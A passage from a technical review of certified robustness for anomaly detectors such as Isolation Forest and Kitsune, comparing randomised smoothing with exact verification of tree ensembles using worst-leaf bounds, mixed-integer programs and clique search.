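This formula gives a larger radius than the proof supports. It assumes that the excess is smallest when the change leaves the envelope at a single time step, but spreading the excess over all the steps in proportion to their slack makes it smaller. By the triangle inequality, the smallest possible excess is r − R. With 50 time steps, a slack of 0.1 at each and r = 1, the published formula gives a radius of 0.61, but the proof supports only 0.29. Some of the reported radii also seem impossible because they reach 2.35 with σ = 0.5, while 1,000 copies can certify a Euclidean radius of at most 1.23.

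This error does not affect the share of windows with a radius above zero, because both formulas are positive exactly when r exceeds R. It does not affect the F1 scores either. The next table shows how the share and the F1 score changed with σ for COUTA on the server data, where the F1 score without smoothing was 0.675.

| σ | F1 with smoothing | Windows with a radius above zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.504 | 52.4% |
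| 0.5 | 0.624 | 78.0% |
| 1.0 | 0.673 | 83.3% |
| 2.0 | 0.315 | 94.7% |

The certified share keeps rising with σ even after detection has collapsed, so choosing σ to maximise that share would give the worst detector in the table. F1 is highest at σ = 1.0, which suggests that moderate noise does not always harm detection.

Results varied widely between datasets and detectors. At σ = 0.5, COUTA's F1 score rose from 0.794 to 0.961 on soil moisture and telemetry data but fell from 0.911 to 0.706 on Mars rover data. The score of DeepSVDDTS, another neural detector, barely changed on water data (0.513 compared with 0.512). For that detector, 99.5% of windows had a radius above zero. All these F1 scores are raised by point adjustment, which counts a whole anomalous stretch as detected if the detector flags any point in it.

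### Certified detectors for network traffic

Wang and colleagues also certified Kitsune, an intrusion detector trained only on benign traffic, as an Isolation Forest can be. Kitsune uses small neural networks to reconstruct each record and raises an alarm when the reconstruction error is too large. BARS starts from Gaussian noise and learns to stretch and reshape it for each feature.

This raised the mean certified radius from 0.195 to 0.421 on traffic from the Mirai botnet dataset, and from 0.782 to 1.306 on a dataset of flooding attacks. These radii are for benign records, so they measure resistance to false alarms rather than to evasion.

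The measure also favours uneven regions, because it averages the largest change permitted in each feature. With two features, a circle of radius 1 has a mean of 1.0. An ellipse that permits a change of 3 in one feature and 0.2 in the other has a mean of 1.6, although it covers a smaller area and gives little protection against changes in the second feature.

Kitsune's alarm threshold also involved a trade-off, because the setting with the best F1 score did not give large radii. BARS uses the detector's gradients to choose the shape of its noise, but a forest cannot provide gradients. A forest's operator could instead try several sets of noise levels and compare them on validation data.

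*CertTA*, by Yan, Liu and colleagues, addresses attacks that combine changes in packet length and timing with inserted dummy packets. These attacks reflect what someone sending traffic can do more closely than a limit on Euclidean distance does.

Nobody appears to have tested randomised smoothing on an Isolation Forest, so its effect on missed anomalies and false alarms is unknown. The results for the neural detectors and decision stumps above are not a reliable estimate for a forest, because the neural detectors can learn smooth boundaries and the stumps were trained on labelled data.

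### What an evaluation should measure

The main measure should be certified recall at a fixed false-alarm rate and radius r. Recall is the share of all anomalies that the detector flags, and certified recall counts only those flagged with a certified radius of at least r. Liu and colleagues define it this way for evasion attacks and use a separate measure for attacks that cause false alarms.

Holding the false-alarm rate constant is essential, because a detector that flags everything has a certified recall of 100% at every radius. Small differences in that rate also matter when anomalies are rare. The credit card dataset has 284,807 records, so an increase from 1% to 1.7% would add about 2,000 false alarms, roughly four times the number of anomalies.

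An evaluation should also report the abstention rate, separately for anomalies and normal records. In one of Li's tests, the abstention rate was 68% with noise on every feature and 8% with noise only on the features an attacker controls directly. If the system treats abstentions as alarms, those on normal records must count towards the false-alarm rate.

The loss on clean (unaltered) data is the difference in recall between the original forest and the smoothed detector at the same false-alarm rate. Comparing them at the same path-length threshold would mix the effect of noise with the effect of a badly placed threshold.

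Suppose a test set contains 200 anomalies and both detectors have a false-alarm rate of 1%. These illustrative counts give the three measures:

| Result for the 200 anomalies | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The original forest flags the record | 160 | 80% |
| The smoothed detector flags it | 140 | 70% |
| The smoothed detector abstains | 10 | 5% |
| The smoothed detector flags it with a radius of at least r | 90 | 45% |

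The loss on clean data is 10 percentage points, the abstention rate for anomalies is 5%, and the certified recall is 45%, with a standard error of about 3.5 points. Plotting certified recall against r would show whether it falls gradually or drops abruptly at the limit set by the number of noisy copies.

A direct test on an Isolation Forest could compare four versions: the original forest, the same forest with smoothing, the smoothed forest with a reset threshold, and a forest refitted to noisy data with its threshold reset. Comparing the second and third versions would show how much of the damage comes from the threshold, and comparing the third and fourth would show what refitting adds. Each version needs several random seeds, because differences between seeds could otherwise be mistaken for effects of the noise.

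## Certifying the original forest without added noise

Smoothing certifies a new detector built around the forest. An operator who has the fitted forest can instead use its splits to prove that no input near a record receives a different label from that record. This proof applies to the base detector f, so the operator adds no noise and the alarms stay the same.

The label changes only if the mean path length crosses the threshold. In the example forest, an anomaly's path lengths add up to at most 755, so an attacker has to push the sum above 755 to change its label. Random forests and boosted trees also compare a sum of leaf values with a threshold, so methods for verifying them carry over to an Isolation Forest. *Incorporating Feedback into Tree-based Anomaly Detection* (2017) treats Isolation Forest as part of a wider class of detectors that add up weights along paths through trees.

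### The worst-leaf bound

The simplest check treats each tree separately. For each feature, we measure the gap between x and the nearest edge of the leaf box, counting zero if x is between the edges in that feature. The distance from x to the box is the norm of these gaps, using the chosen norm. A ball of radius r around x touches the leaf if that distance is at most r.

For a single tree, the exact certified radius is the distance from the input to the nearest leaf with the other label. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives an algorithm that finds this distance in one pass through the tree.

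For a forest, we find the worst leaf that the ball touches in each tree, which is the one with the longest path when certifying "anomaly" or the shortest path when certifying "normal". Every input in the ball lands in one of the touched leaves of each tree, so if the average of these worst path lengths is still on the original side of the threshold, every input in the ball gets the same label.

An example forest has three trees, each grown on four training points with a depth limit of 2. The detector returns "anomaly" when the mean path length is at most 1.8.

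| Tree | Path length 1 | Path length 2 | Path length 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | feature 1 below 0.3 | feature 1 at least 0.3, feature 2 below 1 | feature 1 at least 0.3, feature 2 at least 1 |
| B | feature 1 at least −0.4 | feature 1 below −0.4, feature 2 below 1 | feature 1 below −0.4, feature 2 at least 1 |
| C | feature 2 below 0.2 | feature 2 at least 0.2, feature 1 below 1 | feature 2 at least 0.2, feature 1 at least 1 |

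The point (0, 0) has a path length of 1 in every tree, which is below the threshold of 1.8, so it is an anomaly. Suppose an attacker can change each feature by up to 0.5. In each tree, such a change can move the point into the leaf with path length 2 but not the one with path length 3. The average of the worst-case path lengths is 2, which is above the threshold, so the check fails.

No single input can reach all three of these leaves, because tree A requires feature 1 to be at least 0.3 and tree B requires it to be below −0.4. The highest mean path length inside the ball is therefore (2 + 1 + 2)/3 ≈ 1.67, so the label cannot change there. The worst-leaf bound certifies an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4 for this point, but the nearest input labelled normal is (0.3, 1), at a distance of 1.0.

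The error can build up over many trees. Suppose a normal record has a mean path length of 10 in the example forest and, in half of the trees, a ball around the record touches a leaf whose path is 5 shorter than the record's own. The worst-leaf average is then 7.5. This is just below the threshold of 7.55, so the check fails even if no single input in the ball reaches more than a few of those leaves.

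The bound's advantage is speed. The example forest has at most 51,100 nodes, so one check takes about 0.0005 seconds at the illustrative speed of 100 million steps a second. Finding the largest radius by ten rounds of bisection takes about 0.005 seconds per record, or about 85 minutes for a million records.

### Exact answers from mixed-integer programming

Kantchelian and colleagues find the exact distance to the nearest input with a different label by writing the problem as a mixed-integer linear program. This is an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. For an anomaly x in an Isolation Forest, the program would contain:

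1. A variable for each distinct split, equal to 1 if the altered record x′ falls below the split value and 0 otherwise. Constraints keep these consistent, since a value below 3 must also be below 5.
2. A variable for each leaf, equal to 1 if x′ lands there. Exactly one leaf per tree has the value 1, and it must agree with the splits on its path.
3. A constraint that the path lengths of the chosen leaves add up to more than 755.
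4. The distance from x to x′, which the solver minimises. It can be the ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ distance.

The example forest needs up to 25,500 split variables and 25,600 leaf variables. A solver first lets the whole-number variables take fractional values, which gives a lower bound on the distance. It then fixes variables one at a time to raise the bound. An operator who stops the solver early can still use the latest lower bound as a certified radius.

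Kantchelian and colleagues prove that even deciding whether a tree ensemble gives any input the other label is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

The solver found the nearest differently labelled image for each of 100 handwritten 2s and 6s. It did so for both a model of 1,000 boosted trees of depth 4 and a random forest of 80 trees up to depth 22. But when Kantchelian and colleagues trained 1,000 trees of depth 6 to resist attacks, the solver was still running after a day on a six-core processor.

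Zaro used the same approach on network traffic. The program let only the attacker-controlled features vary, kept counts as whole numbers and kept each mean between its minimum and maximum. When an attacker could roughly double a typical feature, a random forest of 100 trees provably detected at least 99.8% of attack flows, and 300 boosted trees detected essentially all of them. Across all runs, the solver found 55 successful evasions and left 49 flows undecided.

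Zaro did not verify the Isolation Forest. After the attack search, the forest detected only 0.5% of attacks, so no sound method could have certified detection of much more than 0.5% against changes of the same size. Verification measures a forest's robustness but does not improve it.

### Searching for compatible leaves

Chen and colleagues tighten the worst-leaf bound by checking which leaves an input can reach together. They draw a graph with one node for each leaf that the ball touches, and connect two leaves from different trees if their boxes overlap. A clique is a set of nodes that are all connected to each other. A clique with one leaf from every tree is a combination of leaves that some input in the ball can reach.

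This works because the boxes have sides parallel to the axes. If every pair of boxes overlaps, then in each feature the highest lower edge is below every upper edge, so all the boxes share at least one point. An ℓ∞ ball is also a box, so the argument applies to it too. In the three-tree example, the leaves of A and B with path length 2 don't overlap, so no clique contains both.

Checking every clique gives an exact answer. With K trees, n leaves per tree and d features, this takes at most about n^K or (2Kn)^d steps, whichever is smaller. For the example forest, (2Kn)^d is 2.6 billion with two features and about 10⁴⁷ with ten.

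For larger problems, Chen and colleagues divide the trees into groups of two to four, find the worst clique in each group and add up the results. They can then merge the groups and repeat, which tightens the bound each time. In the example, grouping A with B lowers their highest combined path length in the ball from 4 to 3. This brings the average down to 1.67, which certifies the point.

The table shows their results for boosted trees trained in the usual way. Features range from 0 to 1, and the radii are average ℓ∞ distances.

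| Dataset | Trees | Exact radius | Time per record | Certified radius from groups | Time per record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| diabetes records | 20 | 0.049 | 0.06 seconds | 0.042 | 0.02 seconds |
| web spam | 100 | 0.00076 | 47 seconds | 0.0005 | 0.4 seconds |
| particle collisions | 300 | 0.0028 | 68 minutes | 0.0022 | 1.3 seconds |
| handwritten 2s and 6s | 1,000 | 0.057 | 23 seconds | 0.046 | 0.6 seconds |

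Grouping reduces the radius by 14% to 34% but can be thousands of times faster. The web spam model is closest in size to the example forest, with 100 trees of depth 8, but an Isolation Forest's splits are random, so it could be easier or harder to verify.

The method also works with any box in place of the ball. For example, an operator can let the number of bytes rise without limit, allow a delay of up to two seconds and hold every other feature fixed.

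### Euclidean and other distances

A limit on Euclidean (ℓ2) distance makes the problem harder because it applies to all the features together, so a large change to one leaves less room to change the others. Under an ℓ∞ limit, an attacker can make the largest allowed change to every feature at once.

*On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) shows that, even for ensembles of decision stumps, exact verification takes polynomial time for ℓ0 and ℓ∞ but is NP-complete for ℓ1 and ℓ2. The attacker faces a knapsack problem. Crossing a split changes the ensemble's sum but uses some of the perturbation budget, depending on the distance to the split, and the attacker wants the most effect on the sum within that budget. To get a guaranteed bound, Wang and colleagues divide the budget into small steps, go through the features one at a time, and round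 in the attacker's favour.

For deeper trees, the clique search includes an extra check that measures the distance from x to the region where the leaves overlap. In the three-tree example, x is (0, 0), and a Euclidean ball of radius 0.35 around it reaches the leaves of A and C with path length 2, which are 0.3 and 0.2 away. The two leaves overlap, but the nearest point in both is (0.3, 0.2), at a distance of 0.36. This is outside the ball, so no perturbation within the radius can move x into both leaves at once.

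With ensembles of 20 trees and ℓ1 distance, this method took about 0.012 seconds per record, compared with 0.03 to 0.10 seconds for the exact solver. On the 2s and 6s, it left 8.8% of test images misclassified or uncertified, while the exact solver left 8.6%.

For stumps trained on diabetes records, the exact ℓ0 check could not certify any correctly classified test record against a change to one feature. Because the check is exact, this means a successful one-feature attack exists for each of those records, whereas a failed smoothing certificate would not prove that one exists.

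### Recent verifiers and Isolation Forest

Some later work changes the training to make verification easy. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) introduces large-spread ensembles, in which splits on the same feature in different trees must be more than twice the attacker's budget apart. A change to any one feature can then cross splits in only one tree, so the attacker can affect each tree independently. For ℓ∞ distance, this makes the worst-leaf bound exact. Verification takes about N + m log m steps for m trees with N nodes in total. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) extends the idea to boosted trees and reports that existing verifiers do not scale nearly as well.

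An ordinary Isolation Forest does not meet this condition. With features between 0 and 1 and a budget of 0.05, the condition requires that at most about ten trees split on the same feature. In the example forest with ten features, most of the 100 trees probably split on every feature.

Exact verification of ordinary ensembles still takes an unpredictable amount of time. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) reports times between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds, growing exponentially with the size of the model. Boosted trees seemed easier to verify than random forests, so an Isolation Forest may take longer than the times given above for boosted trees.

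Nobody appears to have published a robustness verifier for Isolation Forest. The closest work is on counterfactual explanations, the smallest changes to an input that produce a desired prediction, such as what a rejected applicant would need to change to get a loan. *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles* (2021) added an Isolation Forest to the search for these changes so that the altered record would be plausible.

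Khouna, Emine and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles*, did the same with constraint programming, which searches directly over the intervals between split values. Their main test used random forests of 100 depth-5 trees on ten datasets. Finding the provably smallest change took a median of 1.4 to 11.6 seconds, depending on the dataset. Requiring an Isolation Forest of 100 trees to label the result normal raised the median to between 9 and 43 seconds. The mixed-integer version took 26 to 132 seconds.

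This is very close to verifying an Isolation Forest. If we remove the random forest and start from an anomaly, the same program finds the nearest record that the Isolation Forest labels normal, and the distance to that record is the exact evasion distance. We cannot infer from the published times how long this would take, because the solver had to satisfy both forests at once. But those times show that current solvers can handle the path lengths of 100 isolation trees.

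Böing, Klüttermann and Müller (2022), in *Post-Robustifying Deep Anomaly Detection Ensembles by Model Selection*, verified an anomaly detector made of 1,000 small neural networks, each taking 32 pixels of an image as input. They used a solver to find the largest error each network could make near a normal image, then combined these errors into an upper bound on the anomaly score. This is the neural equivalent of the worst-leaf bound. On 20 images, the bound was within 2% of a score they achieved with a real input. Nobody has measured the corresponding gap for an Isolation Forest.

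They then removed the networks with the largest possible errors until the bound fell below the alarm threshold. For one image, this left 856 networks and barely changed the AUC. The method could also remove trees from a forest, but it protects normal records against false alarms. Removing the trees that give a record the shortest paths would make the record look more normal, which could help an attacker who wants to hide an anomaly.

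### Choosing between verification and smoothing

| | Direct verification | Randomised smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Detector certified | the original forest f | the smoothed detector g, which the operator must deploy |
| Certainty | no sampling error, but a bound may be too loose or a solver may run out of time | an error rate α for each record, and some abstentions |
| Distance | simplest for ℓ∞ and boxes, harder for ℓ1 and ℓ2 | strongest for ℓ2 with Gaussian noise, weak for ℓ∞ with many features |
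| Time per record | about 0.005 seconds for the worst-leaf bound, possibly seconds to hours for an exact answer | about 0.8 seconds for 100,000 noisy copies |
| Access needed | every split value and leaf | only the labels |
| Detection on unaltered data | unchanged | may improve or get worse, and usually needs a new threshold |

The two methods can give very different results for the same forest. In the earlier example with splits at −0.613 and 0.613, direct verification certifies the anomaly at 0 with a radius of 0.613, but the smoothed detector misses it.

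Smoothing does better when the forest contains narrow boxes with the wrong label. Suppose a forest with one feature labels everything normal except values between 0.02 and 0.03, where a few random splits produce short paths. A normal record at 0 has an exact radius of 0.02. With σ = 0.2, about 2% of its noisy copies fall in the box, so the smoothed detector keeps the label "normal" with a certified radius of 0.41. However, if the box contained real anomalies, smoothing would label them normal.

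The stump experiments described earlier also favour smoothing. Horváth and colleagues argue that exact verification is intractable in most settings, but the results of Zaro and of Khouna and colleagues indicate that it is feasible for an operator who needs to check a few hundred records. At 10 seconds a record, however, a million events would take almost four months.

Direct verification is better when the operator has the fitted forest, wants to keep its current alarms and can describe the attacker's options as a box. It also suits audits, because an exact solver that fails to certify a record can produce an input that evades detection. The operator can start with the worst-leaf bound, try groups of trees on the records that fail, and save the exact solver for the most important ones.

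Smoothing is the better choice when a supplier provides only labels, or when the system transforms the data in ways that are hard to write as constraints. It also works for an Extended Isolation Forest, where box-based methods cannot handle the slanted splits. If direct verification shows that the forest's true radii are too small, better bounds cannot help, and the operator needs a different detector. Smoothing is one way to build one, provided the smoothed detector still finds enough anomalies.
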